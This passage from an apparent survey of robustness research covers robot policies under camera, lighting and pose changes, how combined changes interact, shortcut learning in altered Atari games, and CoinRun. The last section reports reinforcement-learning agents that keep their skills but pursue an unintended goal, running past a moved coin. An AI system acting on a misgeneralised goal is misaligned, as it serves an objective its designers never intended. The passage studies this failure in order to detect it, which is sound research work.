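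The policy uses the outside camera to judge the distance between the gripper and the object, which both look small from there, and new shadows or a coloured lamp alter much of that picture. As the gripper approaches, the object fills the wrist camera's picture, and the policy mostly has to keep it centred between the fingers. The object's edges stay in the same place under red or white light. Fei and colleagues argue that this close view is more stable under new lighting and supplies the cues about shape and contact that a grasp needs. In support, three models with wrist cameras still completed between 43 and 67% of their tasks when the outside picture was entirely black.

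The wrist camera also helped when the outside camera moved (59.7% with it, 16.8% without), because LIBERO-Plus leaves the wrist camera in place, so half of the visual input stays familiar. It made no difference when the background changed, and the version without it did slightly better from new starting poses. The two versions came from separate training runs, so small differences between them may have other causes, but the wrist camera almost certainly explains the 43-point gap.

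This protection depends on the wrist camera staying where it was in training. The policy has learned, in effect, that an object in a certain part of the picture is between the fingers. If the camera slips two centimetres along the wrist, an object in that part of the picture is no longer between the fingers, and the gripper may close beside it.

Yang, Dagli and colleagues (2026), in *RoboLab*, tested what happens when either camera moves. RoboLab is a simulated benchmark from Nvidia for policies that learned from a large collection of demonstrations on real robots, called DROID, and none from the simulator. Its 120 main tasks are hard for such policies. The best, π0.5, completed 28%. For the single-factor tests, Yang and colleagues used two simple tasks, putting a banana in a bowl and putting a banana and a cube in a bowl:

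| Change | π0.5 | π0-FAST | π0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light colour | 97% | 93% | 7% |
| Shadows | 100% | 90% | 0% |
| Dim light | 90% | 70% | 70% |
| Overexposure | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Background | 85% | 70% | 25% |
| Table texture | 88% | 60% | 23% |
| Objects moved within 10 cm | 95% | 55% | 23% |
| Objects moved within 30 cm | 63% | 35% | 18% |
| Outside camera moved | 85% | 45% | 50% |
| Wrist camera moved | 60% | 25% | 10% |

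π0.5 succeeded in 90 to 100% of episodes under every lighting change, although the light's intensity varied by a factor of 500. Yang and colleagues say that models in general were robust to lighting, which overstates the result, since π0 never succeeded with new shadows or overexposure. They give no success rate for the unchanged tasks beside these figures, so the table ranks conditions and does not show drops. Each task had about ten episodes per condition. Yang and colleagues themselves put the margin of error on ten trials at about 19 points for a success rate near 90% and 30 points for one near 50%, so the gaps between the lighting rows for π0.5 mean nothing.

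All three policies did worse when the wrist camera moved than when the outside camera did. To see how far a camera could move before the policy failed, Yang and colleagues gave each camera a random displacement d from its normal pose and looked at which displacements went with success. Bayes' rule relates the two:

p(d | success) ∝ p(success | d) · p(d).

Yang and colleagues trained a neural network to estimate the distribution of d among successful test episodes. If all displacements are equally common, this distribution has the same shape as the success rate. Suppose a policy succeeds 80% of the time with its camera within 5 centimetres of the normal position and 10% of the time between 5 and 10 centimetres. Then eight out of nine successes come from the nearer half of the range, and the distribution peaks near zero. If moving the camera did not affect the policy's success, the distribution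 would be flat. For every policy, the curve for the wrist camera had a sharp peak near zero, whereas the outside camera could move farther without preventing success.

The shape of the curve shows where a policy's successes lie, but not how often it succeeds. The displacement also adds metres to radians, so a shift of 10 centimetres counts the same as a turn of about 6 degrees. A user therefore cannot tell from the curve whether sliding or tilting the camera is the greater concern. The same analysis showed a peak for objects about half a metre from the robot's base, which probably reflects the arm's reach.

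### LIBERO-Plus scores in 2026

Newer models have raised the scores on LIBERO-Plus without training on varied scenes. Three studies from 2026 used only standard LIBERO demonstrations for training, and each changed the model's design in a different way.

MCF-Proto changes the way a model expresses movement. Most vision-language-action models describe a movement along axes fixed to the room. Suppose the gripper must move 3 centimetres towards a cup. From one starting pose that movement may be (3, 0, 0) in room coordinates, and from another (0, 3, 0), so the model has to learn two outputs for what is really the same approach. Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads*, let the model predict a rotation R at each step and express the movement along the rotated axes:

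Δx_room = R · Δx_local.

If R turns by 90 degrees between the two poses, the local movement is (3, 0, 0) both times. When expressed as local movements, the demonstrated actions varied along roughly two main directions instead of four.

DIVA (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) is an addition to OpenVLA-OFT that weakens parts of the image with little bearing on the instruction. It multiplies the signal from each image patch by a learned relevance between 0 and 1, which reduces the influence of an unrelated mug without removing it entirely. The third model, ABot-M0, adds a network that estimates the geometry of the scene. In *RoboSeed*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a version of ABot-M0 and ran it once on each of the 10,030 variants.

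The last column below shows a version of OpenVLA-OFT that Fei and colleagues retrained on more than 20,000 recordings from altered scenes. It is the only model in the comparison that had trained on similar variations.

| Factor | OpenVLA-OFT (2025) | MCF-Proto | DIVA | ABot-M0 | OpenVLA-OFT retrained on variations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 56.4% | 69.7% | 62.4% | 65.7% | 92.8% |
| Starting pose | 31.9% | 66.0% | 33.7% | 60.8% | 30.3% |
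| Noise | 75.8% | 84.0% | 79.1% | 90.2% | 89.3% |
| Layout | 74.2% | 82.1% | 76.3% | 79.1% | 77.6% |
| Light | 88.7% | 98.3% | 92.6% | 94.9% | 94.9% |
| Instructions | 79.5% | 80.1% | 80.6% | 83.9% | 85.8% |
| Background | 93.3% | 93.3% | 96.1% | 94.1% | 93.9% |
| All variants | 69.6% | not given | 72.6% | 80.0% | 79.5% |

(OpenVLA-OFT's scores differ a little from those in the first round because the published benchmark contains a different mix of variants. The MCF-Proto study compares its model with the first-round figures.)

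By October 2026, models with no special training had almost solved new lighting and new backgrounds, but they still failed about a third of the time after a change of camera or starting pose. The retrained model scored 92.8% on camera changes, having trained on other camera angles a few degrees away from those in the test. It scored only 30.3% on new starting poses, which its training did not include. That was still higher than the 21.7% scored by the version of OpenVLA-OFT that Fei and colleagues compare it with, which had learned all of LIBERO's tasks together.

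DIVA's image filtering helped with every factor, but it added only 2 points for new starting poses, where the main difficulty isn't visual. On a real arm, Feng and colleagues found that DIVA completed more trials than OpenVLA-OFT in every task they tried, both with extra objects on the table and with a new tabletop.

It is less clear why ABot-M0 handles new starting poses so well. One possible reason is that the policy never receives the robot's joint readings, so unfamiliar readings cannot cause it to fail. Its training script switches off the option that would supply them. This explanation remains a guess because Ma and colleagues have yet to confirm that the setting took effect.

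### Why the rankings disagree

Adding distractor objects is among the most damaging changes in THE COLOSSEUM but barely affects several models in LIBERO-Plus. Differences in the demonstrations explain much of this. LIBERO's scenes already contain objects other than the target, such as a tin of tomato sauce beside the alphabet soup, so a policy has to learn to ignore some objects. In THE COLOSSEUM, according to Pumacay and colleagues, a scene with any distractors is unlike anything PerAct and RVT saw in training.

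Xie and colleagues give more direct evidence, because they changed the training data and kept the test the same. About a third of their demonstrations came from the test setting, and the rest came from other places and tasks, such as opening a fridge. They trained one policy only on demonstrations from the test setting and another on an equally large sample of all the demonstrations, which contained far fewer examples of picking up an object in that setting. The two policies did about equally well under most changes, but with new distractors the first succeeded 75% of the time and the second 44%. Distractors went from a mild factor to a severe one when the training data changed, even though the robot and objects were the same.

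The term "distractor" also covers many kinds of extra object. In KAGE-Bench, the harm from extra shapes depended largely on how closely they resembled the agent. In the robot benchmarks, a random household object beside a red bowl is an easier test than a second red bowl would be.

Camera changes rank differently across benchmarks partly because the benchmarks move the camera by different amounts. Factor World's narrowest setting moves it by at most 2.5 centimetres along each axis, THE COLOSSEUM moves it by about 10 centimetres, and LIBERO-Plus moves it to twice its original distance. When Xie and colleagues widened the range for both training and testing from 2.5 to 7.5 centimetres, the generalisation gap roughly doubled. The chosen range therefore affects where the camera ranks, as the settings do in the Distracting Control Suite.

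The effect of a change also depends on the policy's sensors and how it processes what they capture. Moving an external camera severely affects a model that sees only 2D images from that camera. The effect is milder for OpenVLA-OFT, which has a wrist camera, and mild for PerAct and RVT, which convert what they see into 3D positions. The effect of lighting varies too. π0, trained on different demonstrations for each benchmark, scored 79.6% under new lighting in LIBERO-Plus but between 0 and 70% in RoboLab. A ranking of the most harmful changes may therefore not carry over to another robot, even when the model has the same name.

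Finally, each benchmark can rank only the factors it tests. Xie and colleagues report no results for starting pose, and it is not among the 14 factors in THE COLOSSEUM, but in LIBERO-Plus changing it does almost as much damage as changing the camera. A user can return the arm to the same pose before each task, as Xie and colleagues note, but a failed grasp may leave the arm in an unfamiliar pose halfway through the task, and the policy has to continue from there.

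## Do the effects of several changes add up?

A robot moved to another kitchen faces a new table, new lamps and a new camera position at once. Researchers disagree about whether single-factor scores can predict how well it will work there. Xie and colleagues tested all 21 pairs of seven factors in Factor World. For 16 pairs, changing both factors gave a success rate within 6% of the rate for the more harmful factor alone, so they conclude that factors can be studied independently. Pumacay and colleagues applied all the changes in THE COLOSSEUM together, and their models succeeded at least 75% less often. Fei and colleagues tested pairs of changes in LIBERO-Plus and found that they reduced success more than they would if the factors acted independently, and they call generalisation "intrinsically non-decomposable".

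Much of this conflict comes from what each study compares its results with.

### Three predictions for a pair

Suppose a policy succeeds 90% of the time with no change, 60% after change A, 50% after change B and 40% after both. Whether 40% is a bad result depends on the success rate predicted for the two changes together.

| Assumption | Calculation | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| Only the more harmful change matters | the lower of 60% and 50% | 50% |
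| The effects multiply | 90% × (60/90) × (50/90) | 33% |
| The losses add up | 90% − 30 points − 40 points | 20% |

Xie and colleagues use the prediction in the top row. They take the success rate with both changes, subtract the rate with only the more harmful change, and divide the result by that second rate. Here that gives (0.4 − 0.5)/0.5 = −0.2, so the success rate with both changes is 20% lower than with the more harmful change alone. The policy did better than either of the other predictions.

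The three predictions correspond to different amounts of overlap between the runs that each change causes to fail. Suppose a policy succeeds from 90 of 100 starting positions. Change A alone makes it fail from 30 of those 90, and change B alone makes it fail from 40. If B's 40 include all of A's 30, the policy still succeeds from 50 positions when both changes are made. If the two groups share no positions, it succeeds from 20. If they overlap only by chance, they share about 13 positions, and the policy succeeds from about 33.

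Any success rate from 20% to 50% is therefore possible even if the agent, facing both changes, fails in exactly the positions where it would have failed with A or B alone. A rate below 20% would mean that in some positions the agent succeeds with each change separately but fails with both together. A rate above 50% would mean that adding one change lets the agent succeed in some positions where it would have failed with the other alone.

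### What the covariance in LIBERO-Plus tests

Fei and colleagues look only at successful trials and ask whether the two changes occur together in them as often as chance would predict. Let s be a success rate (not a latent state here), with one digit for each change, 1 if it is present and 0 if it is absent. So s10 is the rate with only the first change. Let S = s00 + s10 + s01 + s11. If all four conditions have equally many trials, then among the successes:

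- the share with both changes is s11/S
- the share with the first change is (s10 + s11)/S
- the share with the second change is (s01 + s11)/S

The covariance is the share with both changes minus the product of the other two shares:

Δ = s11/S − (s10 + s11)(s01 + s11)/S²

Putting everything over S² gives

Δ = [s11·(s00 + s10 + s01 + s11) − (s10 + s11)(s01 + s11)]/S².

After multiplying out the brackets, the terms s11·s10, s11·s01 and s11² cancel, which leaves

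Δ = (s11·s00 − s10·s01)/S².

Since S² is positive, the sign of the covariance depends only on s11·s00 − s10·s01. This is zero when the multiplication rule holds, s11 = s10·s01/s00. In the example, 0.4·0.9 − 0.6·0.5 = 0.06, and dividing by 2.4² gives a covariance of about +0.01. LIBERO-Plus therefore counts the pair as a positive interaction, even though it is 20% worse than the harder factor alone.

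### The LIBERO-Plus pairs

Fei and colleagues tested one model, OpenVLA-OFT, with six kinds of change. They left out reworded instructions because the model makes little use of instructions. They ran 2,000 trials for each change alone and for each of the 15 pairs. The table gives success rates in per cent, with the rates predicted by multiplication in brackets, based on a success rate of 97.1% with nothing changed.

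| | Alone | With background | With light | With camera | With starting pose | With noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layout | 72 | 57 (63) | 57 (61) | 36 (42) | 24 (29) | 45 (53) |
| Background | 86 | | 67 (73) | 38 (51) | 30 (35) | 51 (63) |
| Light | 82 | | | 40 (48) | 30 (33) | 54 (60) |
| Camera | 57 | | | | 19 (23) | 37 (42) |
| Starting pose | 39 | | | | | 22 (29) |
| Noise | 72 | | | | | |

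Every pair did worse than multiplication predicts, by between 3 and 13 points and by about 7 on average. The unchanged rate comes from a separate set of runs, but all 15 pairs would still fall short even if that rate were 100%. Fei and colleagues used a chi-square test to check whether deviations this large would be likely by chance. The deviation was significant at the usual 5% level for twelve pairs, but not for light paired with layout, background or starting pose.

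Seven of the 15 pairs fall below even the additive prediction, which assumes that the two changes never spoil the same run. The clearest cases are background with noise (51% against a predicted 60%) and background with camera (38% against 46%). In these seven pairs, the two changes together must spoil some runs that would survive either one alone. The other shortfalls could occur without any such effect. For example, if a new camera position and a noisy image spoil mostly different runs, the pair falls below the multiplied rate even if combining them does no additional harm.

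The data therefore support the claim that success rates for single changes do not simply multiply, at least for this model. They do not show that generalisation can never be broken down into the effects of single factors. The multiplied rates rank the pairs in nearly the same order as the observed rates, and subtracting 7 points from each prediction would bring 13 of the 15 within 4 points of the observed rate. That correction was chosen to fit these results and might fail for another model, but it suggests that the single-factor scores already contain much of the information needed to predict the results for pairs. Fei and colleagues also attribute the shortfall to entangled representations inside the network, which success rates alone cannot establish.

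### Factor World and THE COLOSSEUM on the same scale

The choice of prediction explains at most part of the conflict between Factor World and LIBERO-Plus. By Factor World's measure, the pairs of factors in LIBERO-Plus are between 18% and 51% worse than the harder factor alone, far outside the 6% band.

The size of the single-factor effects probably explains much of the remaining difference. If effects multiply, adding the milder factor to the harder one lowers the success rate by the same percentage as the milder factor does on its own. A pair therefore stays within the 6% band if its milder factor removes 5% of successes, but not if it removes 30%. In Factor World, the loss from each factor fell below 10 points once the training scenes were varied enough. OpenVLA-OFT had no such training, and each change in the pair experiment lowered its success rate by 11 to 58 points.

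The real-robot pairs do not distinguish between the predictions either. Xie and colleagues measured 52.8% success with a new table texture alone, 55.6% when the background was also new, and 50.0% when new distractors were added instead. Multiplication predicts 51% and 46% for the two pairs, respectively. The percentages are consistent with 36 runs per condition. If that is the number used, the result for each pair is within two runs of both predictions.

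In Factor World, agents did better when distractors were combined with new object textures or new lighting than they did with the harder factor in each pair alone. Xie and colleagues singled out only pairs whose error bars excluded zero, so chance is not the obvious explanation. They do not say why adding distractors would help.

The large drop in THE COLOSSEUM is weak evidence about whether the changes interact, because many mild effects can multiply to a severe one without any interaction. Ten changes that each remove 15% of successes would leave 0.85¹⁰, or about 20%, of them. Ten that each remove 30%, the low end of the benchmark's typical single-factor losses, would leave under 3%. PerAct kept about 19% of its successes when everything was changed, falling from 34.5% to 6.4%. The comparison is rough because some factors were much milder than others and not all apply to every task. Pumacay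 and colleagues conclude that the changes compound to some degree, but they do not calculate the combined drop that the single-factor results would predict.

The researchers also trained PerAct on scenes with all the changes present. Its success rate rose by about 21 points but stayed below its score in unchanged scenes. They infer that the changes make the tasks harder. If so, part of the drop would remain even for a policy trained on such scenes.

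### Following the same run through each change

Repeating each run under each change shows whether two changes make the same runs fail, which success rates alone cannot show. Sawada and Kasahara did this for six policies on LIBERO's tasks in *Beyond Single-Axis Testing* (2026). They fixed 400 combinations of task, starting state and change settings. Each policy attempted all 400 under each of six changes separately (camera, lighting, starting pose, image quality, motor response and instruction), and then under all six together at the same settings. They repeated the procedure at three strengths of change.

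An *emergent failure* is a case in which the policy succeeds under each of the six changes separately but fails when they occur together. A *compensated success* is a case in which it fails under at least one change alone but succeeds under all six. At medium strength, OpenVLA-OFT had emergent failures in 13.5% of cases and compensated successes in 13.75%. Because these offset each other in the average, the success rate with all six changes was almost identical to the share of cases in which the policy succeeded under every change separately, even though the outcomes differed in more than a quarter of individual cases.

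Emergent failures can also be the majority. VLA-JEPA, a model that learns to predict future states, failed in only 13% of cases when all six changes were mild, but three-quarters of those failures were emergent. Single-factor tests would not have predicted these emergent failures. One of the two kinds of case clearly outnumbered the other in ten of the 18 combinations of policy and strength.

A compensated success need not mean that one change corrected another. A run that is close to failing might succeed or fail after any small disturbance. Three of the six policies also choose their actions partly at random, so they may succeed on a second attempt by luck. Sawada and Kasahara repeated the tests for those three, and the rates of both kinds of case changed by less than 3 points. The rates are therefore reproducible, but this doesn't rule out luck, which would also produce similar rates each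 time. Random action choice cannot be the whole explanation, though, because OpenVLA-OFT is not one of the three.

Five of the policies succeeded under all six changes, each tested separately, in more cases than the product of the six success rates predicts, so the changes tended to cause failures in the same cases. Part of this gap arises because the calculation multiplies the raw success rates without dividing by the success rate when nothing is changed. A policy that always fails in the same 3% of cases, whatever changes, would succeed under all six changes in 97% of cases, but 0.97 to the sixth power is about 83%. The study is therefore stronger evidence about individual outcomes than about whether effects multiply.

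### The cost of testing combinations

Seven factors with two values each make 2⁷ = 128 conditions. At 100 episodes per condition, testing one policy takes 12,800 episodes, or about 213 hours on a real robot at one minute per episode. Testing the baseline, the seven single changes and the 21 pairs requires only 29 conditions, but does not measure the effect of three or more changes at once.

A *fractional factorial design* tests a chosen subset of the 128 combinations. In a standard design with 16 conditions, each factor is changed in eight and unchanged in the other eight, so every episode provides information about all seven factors. With 1,600 episodes in total, each factor's effect comes from comparing 800 episodes with the other 800. Spreading the same number of episodes over a baseline and seven single changes would leave 200 per condition, and each comparison would have about twice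 the margin of error.

Testing fewer conditions requires assuming that some interactions are negligible. With three factors, for example, an experimenter might test only four of the eight conditions: no change, light with camera, light with friction, and camera with friction. In this design, the light changes only when either camera or friction changes, but not both. If success is lower in those conditions, the experimenter cannot tell whether the cause is the light or an interaction between camera and friction. The 16-condition design separates the effects of single factors from pairwise interactions, provided that interactions among three or more factors are negligible. However, it still mixes the 21 pairwise interactions with one another in groups of three. A standard fractional design needs 64 conditions, half of the full set, to separate them all.

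The 16-condition design is also difficult to use with fragile policies. Apart from the baseline and the condition with all seven changes, every condition changes three or four factors at once. OpenVLA-OFT's success rate had already fallen to 19% with a new camera position and starting pose, so one or two more changes could leave too few successes to compare. Milder changes would help. The experimenter must also choose a scale for the analysis, because effects that multiply exactly will look like interactions in a model that adds them.

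None of the studies here used a fractional design. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-GAUGE*, reduced the cost by searching for harmful combinations instead. They tested 268 settings of single factors on two models in 18 scenes, then used the most damaging settings to build 7 combinations of broad categories and 15 of specific factors. They kept three combinations, choosing those that harmed both models most without reducing both to zero. Finally, they tested 12 models on each combination in 270 scenes, using a score that is 100 when a change does no harm:

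| Factors changed | Average score | X-VLA | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action noise and starting pose | 16.5 | 52.4 | 43.0 |
| Four, including object size and action noise | 8.5 | 3.5 | 17.7 |
| Eight, including background, light direction and action noise | 2.9 | 0.9 | 4.9 |

X-VLA did best on the first combination but was close to the bottom on the other two, so a model's performance on one combination is a poor guide to its performance on another. The averages show how badly models can do under changes chosen because they are harmful, and ordinary combinations may be much milder. The averages also can't be used to tell whether the changes interact, because Xiao and colleagues did not test all 12 models on each combination's changes separately.

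After running matched single-factor tests, an experimenter can check for combined effects with the least extra testing by adding one condition that includes every change. With seven factors, this makes nine conditions, including the baseline. The added condition reveals failures that occur only when changes are combined, but not which changes caused them. To find out, the experimenter would have to remove changes one at a time from the runs that failed.

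## Does a failure show that the agent learned a shortcut?

Finding which change makes a run fail does not explain why it fails. Researchers often blame a *shortcut*, a cue that goes with success in training but is not what the task requires. The wheeled robot would be relying on one if it treated blue floors as a sign of good grip. But a score can fall for other reasons. The agent's perception may fail on an unfamiliar picture, so that it no longer finds the objects it needs, or the changed task may simply be harder. Each explanation calls for its own control:

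| Explanation | Control | Result that supports the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | Make the suspected cue disagree with what the task requires, while both look as they did in training | The agent follows the cue |
| Failed perception | Give the agent the positions of the objects directly | The drop disappears |
| Harder task | Train new agents on the changed task | They score lower too |

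### The wrong paddle in Pong

In the Atari game Pong, the agent moves a paddle up and down to hit a ball past an opponent's paddle. The game makes the opponent follow the ball with a small delay, so the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle are more than 99% correlated. An agent can therefore win ordinary games by watching the opponent's paddle to decide where to place its own.

Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, discovered this shortcut by building agents whose decisions people can read. Each agent received a list of objects and computed relations between them, such as distances. The researchers trained a small network to choose actions from these relations, then converted it into a decision tree. The tree for Pong compared the vertical positions of the two paddles and largely ignored the ball.

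The researchers then made the opponent invisible while it kept playing. The scores of the readable agents and of ordinary image-based agents fell to the level of random play. New agents that never received the opponent's position learned to play both versions, so the game was still playable with an invisible opponent. Importance maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that affect a decision, had not revealed the problem. They marked both paddles and the ball, as one would expect from an agent that played for the right reasons.

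The tree is better evidence than the scores because it shows which quantities the agent compares. The image-based agents have no such tree, so the evidence for a shortcut comes from how they respond to changes. But making the paddle invisible also makes the picture unfamiliar, which could itself cause a failure.

### Freezing the paddle by editing memory

A paddle that stands still looks the same as any other paddle. To create one, the developers of HackAtari had to work around the fact that the source code of Atari games is not public. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024), in *HackAtari*, overwrite numbers in the console's memory while the game runs. Pong stores the height of the opponent's paddle in two memory cells, 21 and 50. Overwriting cell 50 has no effect, because the game replaces the value at the next time step, but overwriting cell 21 moves the paddle. The altered version works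 roughly like this:

```
after every time step:
    if the ball is moving towards the agent:
        memory[21] = held_height
    else:
        held_height = memory[21]
```

After hitting the ball, the opponent stands still until the agent returns it. The opponent therefore starts moving late, which if anything makes the game easier for the agent.

Delfosse and colleagues trained agents with PPO on ordinary Pong, where the score is the agent's points minus the opponent's and ranges from −21 to 21. The agents averaged 16.0 in the ordinary game and −12.6 against the frozen paddle. Random play scores about −20.

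Such a drop does not require the agent to ignore the ball altogether. Suppose it aims its paddle at the height

w·y + (1 − w)·x,

where x is the height at which the ball will arrive, y is the height of the opponent's paddle, and w is a weight between 0 and 1. In training, y is almost equal to x, so every value of w works and the reward gives no reason to prefer w = 0. If the frozen paddle is 80 pixels away from the ball's height, the agent misses its target by 80·w pixels. With a paddle 16 pixels tall, which reaches 8 pixels to either side of its centre, any w above 0.1 misses the ball.

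Memory editing can also change colours, remove enemies or load another level. HackAtari began with 50 variations of 16 games and grew to more than 220 variations of 33 games. Experimenters can change only what the memory controls, and they must first find the right cells. *JAXtari* (2026) avoids this limitation by rebuilding the games in code that researchers can edit directly.

### Is the changed game harder?

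Delfosse and colleagues also trained new agents on each altered game to control for its difficulty. The table gives average scores for PPO agents and for at least three human players, who practised only on the original game.

| Game and change | Agents on the original game | The same agents on the altered game | New agents trained on the altered game | Humans, original → altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
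| Pong, opponent freezes | 16.0 | −12.6 | 18.1 | −13.7 → −12.2 |
| Boxing, agent can use only one arm | 90.9 | 1.9 | 82.2 | 0.6 → −12.8 |
| Freeway, all cars the same colour | 31.4 | 24.6 | 32.7 | 21.7 → 29.3 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, new maze | 2,312 | 456 | 2,228 | 4,592 → 6,149 |
| Kangaroo, no enemies | 1,838 | 0 | 0 | 2,344 → 12,200 |
| Donkey Kong, no barrels | 3,480 | 0 | 0 | 7,320 → 50,000 |

In the first four rows, the new agents do about as well as the old ones did on the original game, so greater difficulty explains little of the drop. This control does not by itself point to a shortcut, because agents can fail for other reasons. An agent that has memorised a route through one maze fails in another, and a boxer that loses an arm needs new tactics.

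The last two rows fail the control. In Kangaroo, the player is a mother kangaroo who has to climb to her captive joey, but punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points, so agents learn to stay there and punch. Without monkeys, they can score only by doing something that training seldom rewarded, and new agents do not discover it either. A score of zero here shows that the agent never learned to climb. The agent had learned what the game's points reward, so the score does not show that it mistook one thing for another.

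### Why test simplified games on people?

Earlier tests made games harder, so agents' scores might have dropped because of the extra difficulty. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) used human players to control for difficulty, choosing changes that should leave human scores the same or raise them. They argue that if people do better on the altered game while an agent's score collapses, the agent must have chosen its actions for the wrong reasons.

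The researchers tested people on 15 games, with one change to each. Participants practised the original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 minutes, and then played the altered version for 15. The main text reports 128 participants in one place and 134 in another. The appendix supports 128. Of the 160 people who took part, 128 remained after the researchers excluded those who did not finish, stopped playing or had technical problems.

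These are some of the average scores, on the original and then the altered game:

| Game and change | PPO | IMPALA | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, opponent freezes | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15 → −12 |
| Boxing, agent's boxer turns red | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 | −3 → −1 |
| Breakout, paddle and ball turn red | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 8 → 10 |
| Freeway, cars stand still | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
| Frostbite, ice floes stand still in line | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 | 1,373 → 7,540 |
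| Kangaroo, no enemies | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, new maze | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |
| Space Invaders, shields moved by 3 pixels | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 | 238 → 287 |

People's scores rose in 13 of the 15 games and fell in two, Ms. Pac-Man and Bank Heist. IMPALA, an algorithm that gathers experience from many copies of a game at once, coped best of the image-based agents, yet it lost more than half its score in 10 of the 15 games. Blüml and colleagues measure the change as

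((M′ − R′) − (M − R)) / |M − R|,

where M and M′ are the agent's scores on the original and altered games, and R and R′ are those of random play. One of IMPALA's ten losses, in Bowling, exists only because of this correction. Its raw score rose from 45 to 62, but random play scores 90 on the altered version.

The human results show that most of the altered games are not harder for people, but they are weaker evidence about what an agent should be able to do. People already know that ladders are for climbing and that a mother might want her child back, so Kangaroo without monkeys still makes sense to them. They also played the altered version last and could keep learning during those 15 minutes, whereas the agents' policies were fixed. People's scores were also low to begin with. In Pong, they lost badly in both versions, and the PPO agent's −15 against the frozen opponent is close to their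 −12.

Blüml and colleagues conclude that deep reinforcement learning agents consistently rely on shortcuts. The results support this better for some games than for others. In Kangaroo, Seaquest and River Raid, the change removes enemies or restricts shooting, which removes some of the ways agents had earned points. In Pong, the change doesn't affect how points are scored, and every image-based agent except IMPALA fell to −13 or below. IMPALA scored 6, so training on ordinary Pong doesn't always produce the shortcut. It also played ordinary Pong worse than most of the others, and nobody has established which feature of its training or network made the difference.

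### Agents that receive objects instead of pixels

If failed perception caused these drops, performance should not drop in agents that receive the objects directly. Blüml and colleagues tested six such agents, all trained with PPO. Some receive simplified pictures that show where the objects are, and others receive lists of objects and their properties.

Colour changes had little effect on most of the six object-based agents. When the agent's boxer turned red, all six kept at least 85% of their score, while the ordinary PPO agent's score dropped from 99 to −1. In Breakout, a red paddle and ball cut one object-based agent's score by about half but barely affected the other five. The image-based agents' failures under these changes therefore look like failures to find the paddle, the ball or their own boxer. Relying on colour to find the ball is different from following the wrong object, although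 one could call both shortcuts.

Changes to gameplay caused large drops in some games. When the ice floes in Frostbite stayed still, all six object-based agents scored 70 points or fewer, down from between 265 and 2,821. All six also scored zero in Kangaroo without enemies. An inability to recognise objects in a picture cannot explain these failures. However, the readable agents with decision trees lost less than 30% on 9 of the 15 games. In Pong, two of the agents with simplified pictures still scored 12 against the frozen opponent, down from 18 and 19.

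The object lists for Ms. Pac-Man leave out the walls, so an agent that relies on them cannot detect that the maze has changed. Lists that give absolute positions can also tie a policy to particular places on the screen. When the two boxers in Boxing swapped places, five of the six object-based agents did worse, and three of those had negative scores. *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses HackAtari to test agents that instead represent objects by their positions relative to one another.

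### Moving the coin

An agent that has learned a shortcut may still play well but pursue the wrong goal, whereas a confused agent should play badly in general. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, distinguished the two using CoinRun, a Procgen game in which the agent starts at the left end of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Collecting the coin ends the episode and earns 10 points, the only reward in the game. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, beside a wall.

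The researchers then placed the coin at random in places the agent could reach. The agent still avoided the obstacles but usually ran past the coin to the end. They call this *goal misgeneralisation*, meaning that the agent keeps its skill under new conditions but acts as if it were pursuing a different reward. They distinguish it from loss of skill, in which the agent dies or gets stuck.

To make the distinction exact, Langosco and colleagues compare two probabilities for the path τ that an agent takes. The first, p_agent(τ), is the probability that a goal-directed agent would take that path, averaged over possible goals. The second, p_device(τ), is averaged over arbitrary policies, most of which pursue no goal. A failure counts as goal misgeneralisation if the reward is low and p_agent(τ) > p_device(τ). In a small grid world, a policy that walked to the goal's old position had a −log p_agent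 of 14.1 and a −log p_device of 30, so its path was e^15.9, or about 8 million, times as likely under p_agent. For a policy that got stuck, the values were 72 and 69, so its path was about 20 times as likely under p_device. Langosco and colleagues concede that nobody can compute these probabilities for a large environment, so in CoinRun they judged by behaviour.

Running to the end of the level is consistent with at least two wrong goals, "go right" and "go to the wall". When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there. They also examined the critic, the part of the trained system that estimates future reward. Its estimates were highest near the end wall, and showing or removing the coin made no detectable difference even there. This answers the objection that the system valued the coin but failed to recognise it in an unusual place, which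 is one form of the perception objection. If that were true, the coin should still have affected the estimates in its usual place. However, the critic does not choose the actions, and the permeable wall test shows that its estimates can conflict with them. The estimates favoured staying beside the wall, but the agent ran through it.

In another test, agents learned to reach a yellow line in a maze, then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. They chose the gem 89% of the time, so they had relied more on colour than on shape. Neither choice is wrong, because training did not establish which feature defined the goal.

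A success rate can be misleading in such tests, because an agent can collect a coin just by running into it. In *CoinRun* (2023), a replication named after the game, the standard agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, only 3.63 percentage points more than a baseline agent's 55.50%. The researchers suggest that the difference may come from the standard agent's greater skill at avoiding monsters and lava, and they saw it run past coins that it had missed. They also present an agent that did learn to seek the coin, but it kept learning in the test levels, without receiving rewards there, so its result is not zero-shot generalisation.

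Small changes to the training levels can remove the ambiguity. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. In another replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), the agent again ran to the end of the level if the coin had always been there during training. After training with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of the level, it found coins anywhere in the level.

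### Robots that ignore their instructions

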